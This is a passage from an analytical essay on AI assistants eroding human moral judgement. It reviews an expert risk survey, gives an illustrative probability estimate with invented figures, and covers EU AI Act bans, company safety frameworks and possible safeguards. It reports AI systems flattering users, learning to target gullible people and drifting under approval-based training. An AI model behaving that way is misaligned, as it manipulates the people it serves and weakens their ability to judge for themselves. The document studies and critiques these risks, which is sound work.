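Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 risks on the MIT list. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in loss of agency.

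For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios, one in which governments and companies carried on as they were, and one in which governments and companies made practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

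| | Existing practices continue | Practical efforts to reduce risks |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe | 18 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Chance of catastrophe from loss of agency | At least 5% | Between 5% and 10% |

Loss of agency was not among the five risks with the highest average severity, which scored from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. It was also outside the top five when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, while 22.1% chose disinformation and mass influence. Overreliance on AI, the listed risk most similar to loss of agency, ranked eighth among these worries but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have worried about something the severity scale did not capture.

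The scale was poorly suited to measuring lost agency. MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the study's interactive charts, lists ten areas of harm, including deaths, money, civil rights, democracy and privacy. None covers people's ability to judge for themselves. Experts therefore translated lost judgement into other kinds of harm, and they did so in different ways. One expert mentioned suicides linked to dependence on chatbots. Another cited financial losses from careless delegation, but also gave a 10% chance of catastrophe because of gradual disempowerment and locked-in values.

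An average severity score can also hide the chance of catastrophe, which matters most here. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example in which a risk with a 5% chance of catastrophe scores 2.55. A risk with a 45% chance of minor harm, a 55% chance of substantial harm and no chance of catastrophe would also score 2.55.

These results do not mean that experts see at least a 5% chance of moral extinction. The world can recover from a loss of $100 billion, and nobody could establish by 2030 that a loss of judgement was permanent. The experts may also have been unusually worried, since many volunteered and they rated the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. The study is stronger evidence that experts take loss of agency seriously than it is of the probability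 that such a loss would be catastrophic.

Adding the probabilities together would also be a mistake. Eighteen risks with a 10% chance each would add up to 180%. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but if they always occurred together, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this overall chance, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

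### A worked estimate for the assistant

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by splitting the argument into six claims and multiplying their probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier claims were true. He arrived at about 5% by 2070, and later raised this to more than 10%. The same method works for the assistant if the assessor first states exactly what they are estimating.

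This calculation illustrates how to estimate the probability that the assistant, or a successor trained in the same way, will begin to cause moral extinction this century. It assumes the claim about loss, that moral extinction would be an existential catastrophe, because that is a moral judgement. It also uses the revision test as its standard of damage. That leaves four empirical claims, ordered to follow the causal story. All the probabilities below are invented.

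| Claim | Question, assuming that the claims above it are true | Invented probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Will training keep rewarding answers that make people rely on the assistant's judgement? | 60% | 60% |
| Strength | Will the influence work on almost everyone, including people who resist it? | 20% | 12% |
| Damage | Will people lose the ability to revise their values, and not just change their opinions? | 50% | 6% |
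| Permanence | Will nothing ever restore that ability? | 2% | 0.12% |

The result is about 1 in 830. The driver gets the highest figure because approval ratings have already helped make a chatbot flattering. Strength gets a lower one because the measured effects on people were limited and mostly faded. The evidence doesn't determine any of these numbers, so someone else could reasonably choose very different ones.

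Permanence is the weakest claim, so it is the most useful one to vary.

| Chance of permanence | Chance of moral extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006%, or 1 in 17,000 |
| 2% | 0.12%, or 1 in 830 |
| 20% | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |

Someone impressed by how often conditioned societies have changed course could reasonably choose a low figure, while someone who thinks worldwide influence would remove the outsiders who usually made such changes possible could reasonably choose a high one. The result varies by a factor of 200, so an assessor should report the range and explain what it depends on. The chance of grave damage that may be temporary is 6% across the whole range, and it might justify action even if the chance of permanent damage were tiny.

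The other inputs are uncertain too. If the driver ranges from 30% to 90%, strength from 5% to 50%, damage from 25% to 80%, and permanence from 0.1% to 20%, the result ranges from about 0.0004% to 7%. Reporting only 0.12% would suggest far more knowledge than anyone has.

### How linked claims distort the result

The calculation goes wrong if the assessor estimates each claim separately and forgets that some claims make others more likely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are two possible futures. In one, a single assistant dominates the world, and in the other it still has serious rivals. Assume that within each future, strength and permanence have no further effect on each other.

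| Future | Chance of this future | Strength | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant dominates | 20% | 60% | 8% |
| Rivals remain | 80% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Average over both | | 20% | 2% |

Multiplying the two averages gives a 0.4% chance that the influence is both strong and permanent. The correct calculation treats each future separately:

(20% × 60% × 8%) + (80% × 10% × 0.5%) = 0.96% + 0.04% = 1%.

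If the driver and damage figures stay at 60% and 50% in both futures, the chance of moral extinction becomes 0.3% instead of 0.12%. The 0.12% figure is wrong because it uses the average chance of permanence over all futures. The calculation should use the 5% chance of permanence in futures where the influence has already worked on almost everyone. Competition is a good reason to doubt that the influence will become that strong, but if it does, competition has probably already failed and is less likely to end it.

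Links between claims can also make the estimate too high. A company that pushes its users harder strengthens the driver of the risk, but it also makes users more likely to notice and leave, as Velez's covert experiment suggested.

### Counting the same harm twice

Adding the risks for all three roles can count some futures twice. One point for takeovers, one for other catastrophes, and 1.2 for moral extinction (using the highest figure for permanence) add up to 3.2 points. But a group might use the assistant to seize power and then condition everyone permanently, which would be both a takeover and moral extinction. If such futures make up 0.8 of the 1.2 points, the takeover figure already includes them, and the total should be 2.4. An assessor can avoid this mistake by first listing the possible futures and putting each one in a single row.

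The chance of recovery is also easy to count twice. The earlier formula for expected loss multiplied the value of the future by 1 − q, where q is the probability that people recover. Here q is 98%, so 1 − q is the 2% probability of permanence, which the 0.12% estimate already includes. If a conditioned world kept a fifth of the future's value, the expected loss would be 0.12% × 0.8, or about 0.1% of that value. Multiplying by 1 − q again would make the answer fifty times too small.

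The 0.12% covers only one way moral extinction could happen. A government might condition its citizens deliberately, or rival assistants might learn from one another's answers. People might also lose their influence through gradual disempowerment without any single company being responsible. Each possibility needs its own estimate, and an assessor who combines them has to check again that no future is counted twice.

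## Setting thresholds and safeguards

Companies and governments mostly manage the most serious AI risks with thresholds. A company tests each new model and must add safeguards or hold the model back if it crosses a set level of danger. This suits a risk such as biological weapons, because testers can check whether a model supplies steps that a novice would otherwise lack. Mass influence is harder to handle this way, because a single conversation rarely does anyone much harm.

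### What European law bans

The European Union's AI Act bans a few practices outright. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, the bans on harmful manipulation and social scoring have applied since 2 February 2025. The manipulation ban has three main conditions:

1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
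3. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The law firm Arthur Cox points out that the conditions are cumulative, so a case fails if any one is missing. The European Commission has issued detailed guidelines on the bans, but Wiggin, another law firm, notes that they are not binding.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone. The company in the assistant example therefore could not escape the ban just by showing that the flattery was an accident of training. It could more easily dispute the harm. If a daughter visits her father less often, he may be harmed even if she is not. The Act counts harm to other people, but a regulator would have to trace the father's harm back to her conversations with the assistant. The Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, but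 someone must still connect them to a particular system.

The social scoring ban covers companies as well as public bodies. It forbids rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. It would apply to a city that refused someone a school place for jaywalking, but not to the assistant, which can reward its users with praise without scoring them.

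### The code of practice for the largest models

The Act also has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The most capable of these count as posing "systemic risk", and their developers must assess and reduce that risk. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published a code of practice that explains how. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts the code as a way to show compliance with the Act. The Commission planned to start enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

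The code names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. It gives extra weight to long conversations and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect. It also treats a risk as more serious if it grows with the number of users or is hard to reverse, two of the properties that matter most for moral extinction.

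But the assistant's influence on people's views of family duty was not strategic, because nobody planned it. A systemic risk under the Act must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and exploiting people's weaknesses may not require such capabilities. The chatbot that learned to target gullible users in Williams's experiment was a small model, well below the size at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

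The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) complained that the code's language on manipulation was too abstract to act on. It wanted the code to name specific threats to elections, such as personalised political advertisements and faked voice calls that discourage people from voting. The companies that signed the code have been trying to fill this gap themselves. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that, at its third meeting, the signatories' taskforce was still discussing which scenarios would be realistic enough to test.

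### What Google DeepMind tests for

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, still calls the threshold exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions, enough to cause severe additional harm. The framework treats harmful manipulation purely as misuse, so the threshold would not cover an assistant that weakened its users' judgement without anyone misusing it.

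DeepMind recommends only moderate security against theft for models that reach this level, reasoning that the harm would come relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. That is fair for a propaganda campaign, which journalists and rivals can expose. Slowness helps less when the harm is a gradual loss of judgement, because people may be less likely to notice it, even though they have more time to respond.

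The tests behind the threshold are experiments on people. Google DeepMind (2026) describes how researchers measure participants' attitudes and then randomly assign them to one of three conditions: no AI, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, or a model not explicitly instructed to do so. The researchers then measure attitudes again, give participants a chance to act on them, and explain the experiment. They look at efficacy (whether the model changes people's minds or behaviour) and propensity (how readily it resorts to manipulative tactics). Propensity is a useful addition because a model that rarely succeeds could still do a lot of damage by trying constantly. But like the persuasion experiments described earlier, this design cannot show what years of use would do.

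Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but says it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI used to test its models for persuasion before releasing them. The top danger level in its old framework, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described a model persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk when it dropped persuasion as a risk category in April 2025.

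OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks a capability only if the risk from it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it stopped tracking persuasion because persuasion risks did not fit these criteria and many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse such as covert influence operations.

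Moral extinction would easily count as impossible to remedy, but it would not count as severe if everyone stayed alive and the economy kept growing. This is a problem with the definition, which measures harm only in injuries and dollars.

Fortune (2025) reported that several critics objected to the removal. Mowshowitz accepts that society also has to respond to persuasion, but denies that this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. The company does have a reasonable point about testing. A test before release measures a model's persuasive skill, but not the reach, timing and opposition that determined the outcome in the care-home example. Monitoring a product in use could reveal those factors, but a company that monitors itself is unlikely to expose a campaign it has been paid to run.

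Harmful manipulation has since returned to companies' lists of risks, largely because of new laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian requirements, includes it but sets no danger levels for it. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) added manipulation after the EU code and state laws in California and New York, and the company is still researching how to test for it. Anthropic covers it in the framework it wrote to comply with regulation, but not among the thresholds of its voluntary safety policy. None of these documents shows that the laws have changed how the companies' products influence people.

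### How slow change can pass every test

Whether a test detects slow change depends on what the tester compares. Suppose 60% of adults can state a good case against one of their own moral views. Ten companies then offer similar assistants, and over ten years the share falls to 50% among users of any of them and 56% among non-users. A regulator will act on any difference of five points or more.

| Comparison | Difference | What it leaves out |
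|---|---|---|
| This year's assistant with last year's | 1 point | The total over ten years |
| One company's assistant with its rivals' | 0 points | Anything that all the assistants do |
| Users with similar non-users | 6 points | Effects that have spread to non-users |
| Users now with users ten years ago | 10 points | Nothing, but it includes changes with other causes |

The regulator would act on the last two comparisons but not on the first two, and existing rules tend to use the first two. The EU code allows a company to treat a new model as similarly safe to an earlier one and to disregard minor increases in capability. It limits the resulting drift by requiring that the earlier model went through a full risk assessment or was on the market before the code appeared. DeepMind considers what other companies' models can already do, reasoning that one more model of the same kind adds little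 risk. That is sensible for a single company, but if all ten companies reason this way, none of them takes responsibility for the total risk. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival.

Responsibility can be unclear even within one product. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, point out that an AI system may combine one company's model with other companies' tools, memory and data. The law assigns duties to roles such as provider or importer, but the company in that role may not have controlled a given decision. If the assistant's model were balanced but a separate memory service kept feeding it information about what each user liked to hear, each supplier could show that its own part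 worked properly.

Harm that builds up across many systems is what Kasirzadeh called accumulative risk, and thresholds for single models are badly suited to it.

### Decisions that people hand over willingly

Most of these rules concern manipulation, but people can also give up their judgement without being manipulated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a separate risk to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. It cites early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and make people too ready to accept its answers. It also reports that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom have become lonelier and less sociable. The report comes closer to addressing loss of agency than any company threshold does, but it only advises governments, and it sets no limits and recommends no particular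 policies.

In November 2026, AI leaders publicly disagreed about whether people should willingly hand decisions over to AI. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

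In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, though Axios stood by its report. Amodei said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that an AI system governing society is very different from one completing a task such as driving a car.

Everyone who spoke on the record supported human control in some form. But people can keep formal control and still lose their judgement, for example if voters and ministers approve whatever their assistants recommend. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is easy to apply to a car, but harder to apply when a billion people each ask for advice on one small moral question at a time, because no one hands over the power to govern in any single request.

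### The case against wider rules

These gaps do not justify a general rule against eroding people's judgement. Companies would struggle to know what it prohibited. Even the existing ban requires case-by-case assessment, as the law firm Freshfields notes, and a broader one would leave more to the regulator's discretion. A cautious company might make its assistant refuse all moral questions, and carers would lose a useful source of advice. A strict limit on changing people's beliefs would also have prohibited Costello's chatbot, which talked people out of conspiracy theories.

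A second objection is that safeguards can be paternalistic. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, observe that measures to protect people often clash with respect for their autonomy. It would be odd to defend adults' agency by forbidding them to choose an assistant they like. This objection is stronger against rules for users than against rules for companies. If the law stopped a company from training its assistant on raw approval ratings, users would still be free to ask it anything and ignore its answers.

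The most serious objection is that governments want to influence opinion too. An official who can order a company to correct a drift in people's values can use the same power to cause one, and China already requires chatbots to uphold the state's values. Jenkins and colleagues warn of a similar danger in monitoring, where records kept to hold AI systems accountable can become a form of surveillance.

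Some rules are harder to abuse in this way. A law could require AI companies to disclose what they reward in training and to give independent researchers access, without letting anyone dictate what an AI assistant says. Public surveys could measure whether people can argue both sides of a question rather than which side they take. A hostile government might still twist such a survey by treating disagreement as poor judgement, but it would gain much less than from direct control over an assistant's answers.

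### Safeguards for each driver

The right safeguard depends on what drives the influence. The evidence for most of them is thin.

| Safeguard | Driver it addresses | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training on long-term approval | Rewards for pleasing users | None from real users, and a simulation suggests that it can backfire |
| Penalties for shifting preferences | Rewards for pleasing users | Worked in a simulation, at a commercial cost |
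| A variety of providers | Someone directing the influence | Helps mainly when people try the alternatives |
| The right to leave | Rewards or direction | Some benefits from leaving social media |
| Monitoring of whole populations | Change that nobody intends | Surveys can detect change, but may not lead to correction |
| Protection for children | All three | A trial in mathematics, but none in moral judgement |

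**Rewards for pleasing users.** Asking people weeks later whether advice helped should expose mistakes they can see for themselves, such as a ticket that was never booked. It won't expose a change in the standards they judge by, and in Carroll's simulation, such changes increased when the system planned further ahead.

Penalising shifts in users' tastes worked far better in the same simulation. But the researchers knew those tastes exactly, whereas a real company would have to estimate how its users would have changed without its influence. The penalty would also discourage an assistant from helping someone overcome a prejudice. A narrower version could penalise only the shifts that make users easier to please. Since the penalty reduced engagement, there is a case for applying it to every large provider or to none.

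Competition among assistants protects people from deliberate influence only if they try the alternatives. In a 2025 study of American internet users, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that asking people to choose their search engine raised Bing's share by only about one percentage point. When they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, about a third wanted to keep using it. Chen and Yang found much the same among students in Beijing, where access to foreign news had little effect until the students had a reason to try it. A regulator that relies on competition should therefore encourage people to try other assistants, as well as making sure that other assistants exist.

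Publishing an assistant's hidden instructions also helps, though sometimes only after the harm is done. After Grok's unprompted remarks about South Africa in May 2025, xAI began posting the chatbot's instructions online. Grok still praised Hitler that July, but outsiders could quickly point to an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Published instructions would reveal less if an owner had built the bias into the model during training.

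The right to leave has better evidence behind it. In 2018 Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Americans to give up Facebook for four weeks. They became slightly happier and less polarised on political issues, though they also knew less about the news, and they used Facebook about a fifth less afterwards. But a legal right to close an account does not solve the problem of having to leave alone. In another experiment, American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month while their friends stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave together.

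People may also stay with an assistant because it knows them well. Anthropic lets customers move their data and Claude's memory of them to another service, which makes leaving easier. But a new assistant that starts from those memories might continue the same influence. Users should probably be able to choose between moving their records and starting afresh.

If people change without anyone intending it, there may be no faulty reward or hidden instruction to find, so an assessor has to look for changes in the people themselves. Detecting small changes requires a large survey. Suppose about half of adults can do well on a test of moral reasoning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of five percentage points between users and non-users of an AI assistant, a survey would need roughly 1,600 people in each group. For a one-point gap, it would need about 39,000 in each. Governments already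 run labour surveys of that size, so an annual survey is feasible, but it could not establish what caused a decline or make anyone reverse it. It would work best alongside trials that randomly give people different versions of an assistant.

Protecting children deserves priority because a generation that never learned to judge for itself could not pass the ability on. Protecting them is also harder to criticise as paternalistic, since adults already make many decisions for children. Recent laws have mostly relied on age limits and warnings. Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025. Platforms closed about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks, which shows that a government can at least partly enforce an age limit. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to remind children every three hours to take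 a break and that they are not talking to a person. Neither law directly protects children's opportunities to practise making moral judgements.

A children's version of the assistant could instead work like the hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish trial. It could ask what a child thinks about a quarrel, and how the other child might see it, before offering any opinion. Schools could test this version with the trial of moral judgement proposed earlier for new users.
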